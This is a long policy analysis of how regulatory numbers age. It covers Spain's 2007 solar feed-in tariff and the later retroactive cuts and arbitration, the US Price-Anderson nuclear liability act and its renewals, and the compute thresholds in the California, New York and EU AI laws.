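This kind of guaranteed price is called a feed-in tariff. *Real Decreto 661/2007* (2007), published in Spain's official gazette, the BOE, set separate tariffs by size for photovoltaic plants, which use panels to turn sunlight directly into electricity. A plant of up to 100 kilowatts earned 44.04 cents, one of up to 10,000 kilowatts earned 41.75 cents, and a larger one earned 22.98 cents. After 25 years, the owner would receive 80 percent of the tariff for as long as the plant ran. All Spanish electricity customers shared the cost.

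Under the decree, the tariff rose each year with consumer prices, less a quarter of a percentage point, which raised the small-plant rate to 45.5 cents in 2008. The government would review tariffs in 2010 and every four years after that, but a review would not affect existing plants or any that started operating before the second January after the review.

The decree also set a target of 371 megawatts of photovoltaic capacity. Once Spain reached 85 percent of that target, the government had to announce a closing date at least 12 months away. Plants that registered before that date would get the tariff, and later ones would get only the market price unless the government wrote new terms.

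The cabinet set the tariff by royal decree, a regulation made under an existing statute, in this case the Electricity Sector Law of 1997. It could replace the decree with another without a vote in parliament, so a change to the tariff could be blocked at far fewer points than a change to New York's subway fare.

### How 371 megawatts became more than 3,000

Officials based the tariffs partly on cost data they collected from existing solar plants at the end of 2006, according to *A Cautionary Tale* (del Río and Mir-Artigues, 2014). The officials wanted investors to earn about 7 percent a year, but projects in the best locations earned between 10 and 15 percent.

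A fixed tariff turns any fall in costs into profit. Suppose a plant costs €100,000 and earns €8,580 a year after running costs for 25 years, a return of 7 percent. If an identical plant costs €78,000, the return is 10 percent, and at €55,000 it is 15 percent. The decree's yearly adjustment made this worse because it followed rising consumer prices while panel prices fell. Similarly, a computing-power threshold in an AI law can become outdated as developers need less computation to reach the same capability.

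Returns were high for several reasons besides cheaper panels. The strong euro reduced the price of imported panels further, and banks sometimes lent the full cost of a project. The decree had also raised the tariff for medium-sized plants by 82 percent. Investors could divide a large site into many small plants and collect the highest rate on all of them, while still saving money by building on a large scale.

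The target did not limit the number of plants. According to the energy regulator, CNMC (2007), Spain had reached 91 percent of the target by 31 August 2007, three months after the decree. On 27 September the government set the closing date 12 months ahead, the shortest notice the decree allowed. SolarPlaza's *Exploding Spanish PV Market Interesting For International Investors* (2007) noted that nothing limited how much capacity could qualify during those 12 months.

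The decree required the regulator to consider how long a typical plant took to build when it proposed a closing date. But according to del Río and Mir-Artigues, a solar plant took only 6 to 12 months to build, so investors could still start and finish one after the date was announced. The government had also published a draft with much lower tariffs, which gave investors a reason to hurry. Companies connected nearly 500 megawatts a month between June and September 2008.

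Two of the people del Río and Mir-Artigues interviewed doubted that the notice period caused the rush, because the tariff had already attracted many projects by September 2007. That may be true of some projects, but the surge in the last four months suggests the deadline mattered too. The central government also reacted slowly. Most plants registered with regional governments, which sometimes took weeks to pass on the information, and ministers do not seem to have understood the scale of the boom until about April 2008.

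Capacity was 3,116 megawatts when the new rules took effect in late September and more than 3,200 by the end of the year, almost nine times the target. The table uses del Río and Mir-Artigues' figures for the subsidy, which is the amount paid above the market price.

| Year | Subsidy to photovoltaic plants | Share of Spain's electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | €40 million | 0.04% |
| 2007 | €194 million | 0.16% |
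| 2008 | €991 million | 0.96% |
| 2009 | €2,634 million | 2.45% |

### The tariff deficit

Spanish customers hardly noticed this cost at first because governments had held down retail electricity prices since 1997. Adjusted for inflation, prices were about the same in 2011 as in 1996. The regulated prices did not cover everything the system owed to generators and networks. The shortfall, called the tariff deficit, became a debt that future customers would repay.

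California's rate freeze had opened a similar gap between costs and prices, and its utilities ran out of money within months. Spain's utilities could sell their claims to financial investors, and from 2010 a government-managed fund did this for them. This kept the companies solvent but let the debt build up for years. By the end of 2012 the debt exceeded €29 billion, about 3 percent of Spain's yearly output.

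Subsidies to photovoltaic plants from 2007 to 2012 add up to about €11.4 billion, so they could account for at most 40 percent of the debt. The system also subsidised wind farms and conventional power stations, and governments had chosen not to raise prices. But solar was an obvious place to look for savings, since in 2009 it received more than half of all renewable subsidies and produced less than an eighth of renewable electricity.

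### Lower tariffs for new plants

The first response, Royal Decree 1578/2008 (BOE, 2008), did not change the terms for existing plants. It applied only to photovoltaic plants that registered too late for the 2007 tariff. It offered 34 cents for small rooftop plants and 32 cents for the rest, for 25 years, and limited how much capacity could qualify each quarter. The solar industry association had already accepted a cap but wanted it above the 1,200 megawatts that the government had proposed, according to Renewable Energy Magazine's *Spain's solar industry association to accept cap and lower feed-in tariff*.

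The 2008 decree also had a better revision clause. If applicants filled more than 75 percent of a quarter's quota, the tariff for the next quarter fell automatically, by up to 2.6 percent. Officials no longer had to guess the cost of panels, because a rush of applications meant that the tariff was too high. In 2009 developers applied to build about 4,400 megawatts of ground-mounted plants against a target of 500, which showed that even 32 cents was generous. By the second quarter of 2011, after a further cut by decree, the tariff for ground-mounted plants was 13.5 cents.

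Germany had been lowering its tariff for new plants every year since the early 2000s, and in 2009 it linked the size of the cut to the amount of new capacity. The tariff still fell too slowly when panel prices dropped by about 40 percent in 2009, and the government had to make extra cuts in 2010. Germany avoided changing the terms for existing plants, but its formula was not the only reason. It was also willing to pay for much more solar power than Spain, and it charged the cost directly to customers.

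### Cuts for plants already built

Lower tariffs for new plants did not affect those that had registered in time for the 2007 terms, which made up about 80 percent of Spain's photovoltaic capacity. In 2010 the government set out to save €4.6 billion over three years, half of it from solar. A decree that year limited the tariff for existing plants to 25 years, which the government later extended to 28 and then 30.

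A second measure in 2010 limited the hours per year for which a plant could receive the tariff. Officials calculated these hours by dividing a plant's yearly output by its capacity, so a 100-kilowatt plant that produced 150,000 kilowatt-hours was counted as running for 1,500 hours. Plants with fixed panels could collect the tariff for only 1,250 hours and had to sell the rest of their output at the market price. With a tariff of 45 cents per kilowatt-hour and a market price of 4 cents, this plant's yearly income would fall from €67,500 to €57,250, or by 15 percent. Two investors told del Río and Mir-Artigues that some developers lost as much as 30 percent. An owner with a large loan lost an even bigger share of the income left after repayments.

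The government imposed the cap on hours by royal decree-law, an emergency measure that immediately has the force of a statute but needs confirmation by the lower house of parliament. It used another in January 2012 to stop offering tariffs to new renewable plants. A tax on electricity generation followed in December, and early in 2013 another decree-law slowed the yearly increase in tariffs.

In July 2013 Royal Decree-law 9/2013 repealed the 2007 decree and replaced the fixed tariff with a "reasonable return", for old plants as well as new ones. The government estimated what a standard plant of each type would cost to build and run. It then topped up the market price so that such a plant would earn the average yield on ten-year government bonds plus three percentage points, about 7.4 percent before tax. The calculation covered a plant's whole life, including the years before 2013, so high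 past earnings reduced later payments.

Solar owners faced an especially clear case of the hold-up problem, because nearly all the cost of a solar plant comes at the start. But the government was also trying to correct a mistake that had made some owners much richer than it intended.

### A frozen price or a fair return

Investors pointed to the clause that protected existing plants from the reviews held every four years. They had relied on it when they chose sites and took out loans, as the government had wanted. In Construible's *APPA valora la nueva regulación de las energías renovables* (2007), the association of renewable producers said the decree gave the industry enough stability to meet Spain's targets for 2020.

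Spain replied that it had promised a fair return and had never promised to freeze the price. According to its preamble, the decree carries out the 1997 law by guaranteeing investors a reasonable return and customers a reasonable share of the costs. The review clause also refers to reasonable returns, measured against the cost of money in the capital markets. On this view, the tariff was a means of providing the return, and a decree could not give investors more than the statute behind it. The 7.4 percent return of 2013 was close to the 7 percent officials had aimed for in 2007, although the new figure was before tax.

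The wording gives each side some support. The protection for existing plants covers only the scheduled reviews and does not mention new legislation, but it would have been worth little to investors if the government could make the same cut by other means a few months later. A fixed price also leaves investors with the risk of high costs or poor output, and Spain switched to a guaranteed return only after the price had proved too high.

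Spanish courts gave the owners little help, and the Supreme Court refused to suspend the 2010 decree. Unlike the American savings firms in *Winstar*, the owners had no contract in which the state accepted the risk of a change in the law. But Spain had signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which requires governments to treat foreign energy investors fairly and lets those investors take disputes to international arbitration. Foreign funds could therefore seek compensation for cuts that Spanish families with shares in a solar farm had to accept.

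### The Eiser award

Investors brought more than 50 arbitration claims against Spain, most of them at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group. By April 2026 it had lost 27 and three were still undecided, according to Libertad Digital's *Tres casos de las renovables siguen pendientes de sentencia* (2026).

The investment fund Eiser won the first award against Spain, for €128 million, in 2017. It had invested in three solar thermal plants, which use mirrors to produce heat that drives a turbine. Such plants had their own tariff under the 2007 decree. The tribunal accepted that Spain could change its rules, but held that fair treatment under the treaty protected investors from a sudden and complete change that destroyed the value of their investments. It found that the 2013 system had done this to Eiser, partly because it based payments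 on a hypothetical standard plant instead of the plants Eiser had financed.

An ICSID committee annulled the award in 2020 because one arbitrator had not disclosed his close professional relationship with Eiser's expert witness. El Español's *España se 'atrinchera' en su batalla por las renovables* (2026) explains that Eiser could bring the claim again because the committee had not rejected the award's reasoning about the cuts. In October 2025 a new tribunal awarded Eiser €262 million plus interest.

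The new tribunal estimated the income the plants would have earned without the cuts and converted it to a present value. Eiser claimed about €444 million, assuming the plants would run for 40 years, but the tribunal allowed only 25. The award still doubled, partly because interest rates had fallen and more of the damage had already happened. Spain asked for annulment again in early 2026, which suspended enforcement. ICSID committees reject most annulment requests.

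### Awards that remain unpaid

By October 2026 Spain owed about €1.75 billion on 27 awards, plus €595 million in interest and legal costs, according to creditors' figures reported in *España condenada en Singapur a pagar 291 millones* by OKdiario, an outlet hostile to the government. As of January Spain had paid only one investor, according to El Periódico's *Bélgica bloquea 482 millones a España por los impagos de indemnizaciones* (2026).

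Spain says European law forbids it to pay. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that the treaty does not cover disputes between EU investors and member states, as UA.News' *Belgian court lifts freeze on €75.76 million in Spanish assets* reports. In March 2025 the European Commission decided that paying one award, to the investor Antin, would be an unlawful subsidy, and ordered Spain not to pay it. Some arbitrators now agree that they have no authority over such cases. In October 2024 two tribunals dismissed claims worth €72 million by a Belgian and a Danish company, according to Economía Digital's *España gana dos arbitrajes a inversores que reclamaban 72 millones*.

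Courts outside the EU have mostly sided with the investors. In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Spain's argument that American courts had no jurisdiction, according to Notimérica's *EEUU rechaza el recurso de España*. Spain is still fighting enforcement on other grounds. *Renewables Investors Defend $400M Of Awards Against Spain* (Hanson, 2026) reported in November that investors had asked a federal appeals court to uphold their victories. Singapore's Court of Appeal rejected a similar claim of immunity in October.

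Investors have had mixed results in Belgium, where they tried to seize air traffic fees owed to a Spanish state company. One court froze €482 million in January 2026 to secure a much smaller award. In October another court released €75.8 million, ruling that collecting the money would breach EU law, as Europa Press' *Justicia belga anula embargo de Blasket contra España* reports.

Even if Spain eventually pays everything, the bill of about €2.3 billion will be smaller than the solar subsidy for 2009 alone. The cuts therefore probably saved money, mainly because most owners who lost income could not bring a treaty claim. This comparison leaves out the effect on later projects. Del Río and Mir-Artigues found that lenders had become more wary of Spain, which raised the cost of financing new plants.

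## The Price-Anderson Act: a nuclear liability bargain renewed since 1957

In 1954 Congress let private companies own nuclear reactors, but a bad accident could have produced claims larger than any of them could pay. Insurers could offer only $60 million of liability cover. Power companies and equipment makers told Congress they would probably stay out of the industry unless their liability was limited.

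The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the nuclear industry's liability for accidents, initially for ten years. Congress has since renewed the Act repeatedly, usually with changed terms, so the bargain has lasted without the bankruptcies and public takeover that ended New York's subway contracts.

### What operators and the government exchanged

The Act required the operator of a large reactor to buy as much liability insurance as private insurers would sell, which was then $60 million. If an accident cost more than that, the government would pay up to another $500 million. The Act capped total liability for one accident at the sum of these amounts, $560 million.

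The cover extended to anyone who might be legally responsible, including the companies that designed the reactor or supplied its parts. A victim could claim from the operator without finding out whose equipment had failed. In 1966 Congress made operators give up some legal defences after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", a serious release of radiation beyond the site. Victims would have to prove their loss and its cause, but not that anyone was at fault. Regulators decided that even the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania did not qualify as such an occurrence.

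Congress required the maximum private insurance available, which has risen from $60 million to $500 million, but it fixed the liability cap at $560 million. According to a draft Nuclear Regulatory Commission report to Congress in Hanson's *SECY-21-0072* (2021), the cap's value in 2019 dollars fell from about $5 billion when Congress set it to $1.5 billion by 1982.

### What Congress changed at each renewal

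The government's power to cover new reactors was first set to expire on 1 August 1967, according to U.S. *Senate Report 109-99*. The table shows the later renewals and what each changed for large reactors.

| Year of renewal | New expiry date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | August 1977 | Government cover shrinks as private insurance grows |
| 1975 | August 1987 | Every large reactor's owner owes up to $5 million after a costly accident |
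| 1988 | August 2002 | The maximum payment rises to $63 million per reactor and follows inflation |
| 2003 | December 2003 | None |
| 2005 | December 2025 | The maximum payment rises to $95.8 million, and its yearly limit also follows inflation |
| 2024 | December 2065 | None to the amounts |

The 1975 renewal changed who would pay if an accident cost more than private insurance covered. The owners of all large reactors would share the excess, including those whose plants were not involved. These payments are called retrospective premiums because the owners pay them only after an accident.

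The new payments gradually replaced the government's cover. In November 1982 the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor. Eighty payments of $5 million came to $400 million, and private insurance supplied another $160 million, so the industry could now cover the whole $560 million itself. From then on the cap rose by $5 million with each new reactor.

The increase was still small compared with the damage a severe accident could do. In 1988 Congress raised the cap about tenfold, from roughly $715 million to $7.3 billion, according to Brown's (2021) *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act*, which was written for a group of nuclear contractors. Congress also required the NRC to adjust the maximum payment per reactor for inflation at least every five years. The adjustments roughly preserved its real value, which in 2019 dollars was $136 million in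 1988 and $131 million three decades later.

In 1988 Congress had also capped an owner's annual payments at $10 million per reactor, but had not indexed the cap to inflation. The 2005 renewal raised it to $15 million and indexed it. Without that change, owners would have taken longer and longer to pay their growing share, and victims might have waited longer for compensation.

Congress made the major changes to the amounts in the laws that renewed the Act, though Three Mile Island probably also increased support for the higher cap in 1988. Some changes didn't need an expiry date, since Congress added the 1966 rule on legal defences between renewals.

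### Who would pay after an accident today

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current amounts. Private insurers cover the first $500 million at each site. Owners share any cost above that equally across 95 reactors, up to about $158 million per reactor. The 95 include one closed reactor in California that still takes part, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If the cost exceeds both layers, owners owe a surcharge of up to 5 percent, which brings the maximum to $165.9 million per reactor and the total cap to about $16.3 billion.

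Suppose an accident at one reactor causes $10 billion of covered damage. The site's insurers pay $500 million, and the owners of 95 reactors split the remaining $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors owes $1 billion, even if the accident happened at another company's plant. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so full payment could take a little over four years.

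| Who pays | $10 billion accident | $50 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers of the site | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Owners of the 95 reactors | $9.5 billion | $15.8 billion |
| Nobody, unless Congress provides money | None | $33.7 billion |

Congress promised in 1975 to review any accident whose damages exceeded the cap and take whatever action it judged necessary. In 1988 it set a goal of "full and prompt compensation", but the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

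No American accident has come near the cap. Three Mile Island led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million in private insurance available at the time, according to the NRC's backgrounder. Insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return any unspent money, which some did. The Act covers harm to the public but not damage to the operator's own plant, so the insurers paid nothing under it towards the reactor cleanup, which cost about $973 million.

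A larger accident is possible. For the draft report in Hanson, the NRC collected cost estimates for the most severe accidents from reactor owners' applications to extend their licences. The estimated costs outside the plant ranged from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion. The 2011 Fukushima disaster cost the public more than $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Three reactors released radiation there. The American liability limit applies separately to each reactor's incident, so it would total $47.8 billion for a similar accident.

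### Why the expiry dates led to revision

A nuclear plant receives cover under the Act when the NRC grants its construction permit, and keeps that cover for the life of its licence. If the Act expired, existing plants would stay covered, but the NRC could not offer cover to new ones. Congress could therefore miss a renewal deadline without forcing existing plants to close or leaving people nearby unprotected.

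Congress missed several renewal deadlines. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to cover new plants lapsed for more than a year from August 1987, for almost seven months from August 2002, and for 19 months from the end of 2003. These gaps did little immediate harm because no company started building a commercial reactor during them. They also gave legislators time to argue about the terms, and five congressional committees worked on the 1988 renewal.

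The deadline was a bigger problem for contractors that ran nuclear sites for the Department of Energy. The Act covered them too, but their contracts usually lasted no more than five years. In September 1987, during the first lapse, the University of California had to either renew its contracts for three national laboratories without Price-Anderson cover or close the laboratories. It renewed the contracts with a weaker government guarantee. General Electric refused a different contract on similar terms.

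Brown writes that the university's decision removed an important deadline for Congress, and that some congressional staff cited the decision as proof that a major contractor would work without the Act. By similar logic, the reactor owners' trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, lobbied against short extensions for the department's contractors in 2002 and 2004, because it feared that helping the contractors separately would delay a renewal for power plants.

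Congress also required agencies to report on whether the Act still suited the industry before each of the 1988, 2005 and 2024 renewals. Companies that wanted to build reactors needed a new law, and legislators who wanted more compensation for victims could ask for it in the same bill. This probably explains why the industry accepted much larger payments in 1988. A review might have achieved less without an approaching expiry date.

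### Forty years without a deadline

In its 2021 report, the NRC advised Congress to renew the Act for only ten years. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021) explains that companies expected to deploy new reactor designs during that decade, and that a short renewal would let Congress correct the Act after seeing the results. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, favours extensions of at least 20 years.

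Congress chose a 40-year extension and put it in a spending law that President Joe Biden signed in March 2024, 21 months before the old expiration date. Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024) describes the main amendment as a change to a single number. The anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear complained in *Biden approves extension of Price-Anderson Act* (2024) that neither chamber had held a hearing on the extension.

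Congress can still amend the Act, but the industry will keep its protection until 2065 even if Congress does nothing. Critics have therefore lost their easiest opportunity to demand something in return. The indexed payments should hold their value over those 40 years, so the long extension is less dangerous than it would have been with the original fixed cap.

The $560 million limit that Congress set in 1957 still applies, unchanged, to reactors with a capacity below 100 megawatts. Their operators do not join the pool that makes retrospective payments. They buy at most $74 million of insurance, and the government covers the rest up to the limit.

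This exception covered little commercial generation while almost all power reactors were large. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) counts about a dozen planned or proposed reactors, and several of the designs it lists are small, including an 80-megawatt reactor intended for Texas. If companies build many small reactors, the government will again carry part of the risk that it had passed to the industry by 1982. The NRC can reduce this problem with a rule requiring small reactors to carry more insurance, and it has been studying whether to do so. If it required more than $560 million, the liability limit would rise to match.

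Congress wrote a different rule for somewhat larger reactors in 2005. A group of units of 100 to 300 megawatts each counts as one reactor if their combined capacity is no more than 1,300 megawatts. A plant with six 120-megawatt units would therefore owe up to $165.9 million after an accident elsewhere, instead of $995.6 million. The NRC cannot change this rule on its own.

Courts can change the bargain too. In May 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to review an Eighth Circuit ruling that people harmed by radiation may rely on state safety standards even if the company met the federal ones. Three other federal appeals courts disagree. According to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open to State-Law-Based Tort Liability for Nuclear Licensees* (2026), a company's liability now depends partly on where it operates. The dispute comes from the wording of the 1988 renewal, and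 an earlier expiry date would have given Congress a natural time to settle it.

### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics say the liability cap makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is, because nuclear companies avoid the full cost of the worst accidents. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that the cap was worth about $22 million a year per reactor under the 1988 terms. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes recalculated the value in 1998 as about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about $600,000.

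Such estimates can differ so much because they depend on how often a severe accident is assumed to happen. If a $50 billion accident happens once in every 100,000 years of reactor operation, the $33.7 billion above today's cap costs an average of $337,000 a year per reactor. If it happens once in every 10,000 years, the average is about $3.4 million. American reactors have not run long enough to show which rate is closer to the truth. For comparison, the average premium for private insurance at a single-reactor site was $1.1 million in 2025, according to the NRC.

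Supporters answer that the Act has cost taxpayers almost nothing and gives victims a fund they can use quickly. The first point is weak because a guarantee has value even if nobody has yet needed it. The second is stronger because a company with unlimited liability can still go bankrupt, leaving its victims to share whatever it has left. Japan sets no limit on nuclear liability, but its government still had to provide financial support after Fukushima. The Act makes every reactor owner contribute, which ordinary liability law would not do.

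This defence justifies the shared fund better than it justifies the cap. Congress could keep the fund and require the company responsible for an accident to pay any remaining damages, as far as its assets allowed. The industry says it would not build new reactors on those terms.

### Proposals for an AI version

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes similar rules for the developers of the most advanced AI models. The developer alone would be liable for a catastrophe, without proof of fault, up to a limit set by law. Developers would have to buy insurance, partly because a catastrophe could cost more than they own. Trout also expects insurers to monitor developers and press for safer practices, though he does not see this as a substitute for regulation. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes a government backstop,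 also modelled on Price-Anderson.

The main objection is that insurers normally set premiums using records of past losses, and they have none for AI catastrophes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, but that insurers are adding exclusions as those losses grow. It treats catastrophic risks as a separate problem.

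Nuclear insurers also had little data in 1957, but they pooled their money and started with a small amount of cover. Missing data therefore does not rule out insurance, though it is a reason to expect a low first layer and a large role for government. Deciding what an AI policy covers may be harder. A reactor accident happens at a known site and releases measurable radiation, while *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what would count as an "AI incident".

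The shared layer would also be hard to copy because few companies develop the most advanced models. Raising $15 billion takes $158 million from each of 95 reactors, but it would take $3 billion from each of five developers.

An expiry date would also work differently for AI. A reactor keeps its cover for decades, so its owner can wait out a lapse. AI developers replace their models within months, so a lapse that left only new models without cover would affect them almost at once. Congress would be under more pressure to renew the law on time but would have less time to reconsider its terms. The choice of date would matter too. A draft House bill in June 2026 would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* (Grande, 2026).

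## Computing-power thresholds in the AI laws of California, New York and the European Union

The AI laws enacted so far are more modest than a nuclear-style liability scheme. California, New York and the European Union require developers of the most powerful AI models to manage severe risks and report serious incidents, but none of them requires a company to get a license before training or releasing a model.

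Each law uses a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which its duties apply. In December 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that most of the models it released that year were below the threshold that California and New York use.

### What training computation measures

A language model contains billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During the first stage of training, the developer's computers run huge amounts of text through the model in fragments called tokens, and adjust the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. A common approximation is that each token requires about six arithmetic operations per parameter:

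training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would therefore take slightly more than 10²⁶ operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 30,000 chips would take about 96 days. At $2 an hour per chip, training would cost about $140 million.

Lawmakers chose this measure partly because a developer can calculate it before training starts, so it knows in advance whether the law will apply. Developers can test what a model can do only once it exists. They had also been getting more capable models largely by using more computation, which made the total a rough guide to capability. A high threshold also had the advantage of excluding universities and small companies.

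President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first to use the figure of 10²⁶, requiring companies to report on models above it. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then state legislators had copied the number into their bills.

### What the three laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to any company that trains a frontier model, which the law defines as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes fine-tuning and other later training, according to JD Supra's *California SB 53*.

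According to a California Assembly committee analysis, a company that meets only the compute threshold must publish a high-level report about each model. A company that also has more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, defined as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), the framework must cover the security of unreleased models and the risks of using them internally, and the company must review it at least once a year. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that don't comply.

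SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety for models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an exchange in which the state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check what they say. It traces this approach to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) and argues that regulators may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 was meant to produce evidence for later laws.

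New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam's *United States*. It also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computation for frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to replace the spending test with California's test of $500 million in revenue.

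The original bill also counted a model as a frontier model only if its computation cost more than $100 million. As computation got cheaper, this test would have exempted more models. In the example above, if the hourly price of a chip had fallen from $2 to $1.40, 10²⁶ operations would have cost $97 million and the model would no longer have met the definition.

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, and can argue that the model poses no such risk. Unless that argument succeeds, the developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later,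 although the EU has postponed other parts of the Act.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Revenue test for the full duties | $500 million a year | $500 million a year | None |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Who can change the threshold | Legislature | Legislature | Commission, unless the European Parliament or member states object |

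### Who can change the number

California's legislators twice considered letting state officials change the threshold. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a stricter bill from 2024, set an initial threshold of 10²⁶ but would have let the state's Government Operations Agency change it by regulation. It would also have indexed its dollar amounts to inflation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he thought a focus on the largest models could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

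An early version of SB 53 would have given the attorney general a similar power to update the definition of a large developer through rulemaking, according to another California Assembly analysis. Legislators removed that power before they passed the bill. The final law requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and send recommendations to the legislature, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. Only a new law can change the computing-power threshold, and the legislature has not passed one.

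A new law could also be slow to take effect. In November 2026 California published recommendations for much stronger AI rules, including mandatory safety standards and the power to shut down a dangerous model (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Legislators can make a law effective immediately only with a two-thirds majority in both houses. The governor can also call a special session, and a law passed in it would take effect about three months after the session ends.

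New York's threshold is also in a statute, so changing it requires an amendment. The deal over the revenue test shows that legislators can agree on an amendment quickly when the governor's signature depends on it. The deal is weaker evidence of what will happen once companies are complying with the law and no veto is pending.

The EU's law has the strongest revision clause of the three. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months, a period they can extend by another three. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, so its drafters expected the number to become outdated.

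The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. It does not appear to have used either power.

### How better algorithms lower the computation a model needs

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some of the world's most advanced. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded to an OpenAI proposal for voluntary limits on AI development. Public estimates of the computation behind Claude had usually been too high.

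The total includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter there pointed out that the word "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having exceeded the threshold. If any did, Anthropic is a large frontier developer under SB 53, but the law would still not require it to publish a report on a highly capable Claude model below the threshold.

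Developers can reach a given capability with less computation when they find better ways to design models, choose data and run training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that such improvements cut the computation needed to about a sixth each year. The general method, explained in Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index*, is to combine many tests into one scale of capability, then compare each model's score with the computation used to train it. This separates the effect of more computation from the effect of better software.

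computation needed after *t* years = 10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ

| Time | Computation for the same capability | Cost at $2 per chip-hour | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10²⁶ | $140 million | At the American threshold |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | $23 million | Below the American threshold, above the EU's |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | $4 million | Below both |

This is drift, because the threshold has not changed but a model just below it can do more each year. The rate at which efficiency improves is uncertain. If it improved only threefold a year, a model with the same capability would need 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations after two years, still just above the EU's threshold. The rate could also be higher than sixfold if outsiders overestimated how much computation recent models used, because they would then have underestimated the gains from better software.

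Anthropic supported SB 53 but described its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs as a starting point. According to ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes it trains its models more efficiently. The recommendation deserves some credence because it would cover more of Anthropic's own models, though competitors with similar revenue would face the same duties.

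However, if efficiency improves sixfold a year, a tenfold cut in the threshold would offset only about 15 months of progress. If California's legislature chose a threshold of 10²⁵ now and the law took effect in January 2028, efficiency would have improved about sevenfold before anyone had to comply.

Legislators could instead lower the threshold automatically each year, much as Congress indexed the payments reactor owners owe under the Price-Anderson Act. But those payments follow consumer prices, which a government agency measures and publishes. No official statistic measures the efficiency of AI training, and companies usually keep the necessary data secret. Anthropic's disclosure also weakens one of the original arguments for compute thresholds, because it showed that outsiders had misestimated Claude's training computation, even though a developer can measure its own.

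### Training after the first stage, and computation during use

Much of the recent improvement has come from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that has the model attempt tasks such as writing code and strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that capabilities grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Developers began to focus on reinforcement learning at roughly the time growth sped up.

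Kaplan gave examples of how much a later training stage can add. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage, so lower is better. The table shows four OpenAI models with their scores on an internal Anthropic capability index, as reported in ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
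| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
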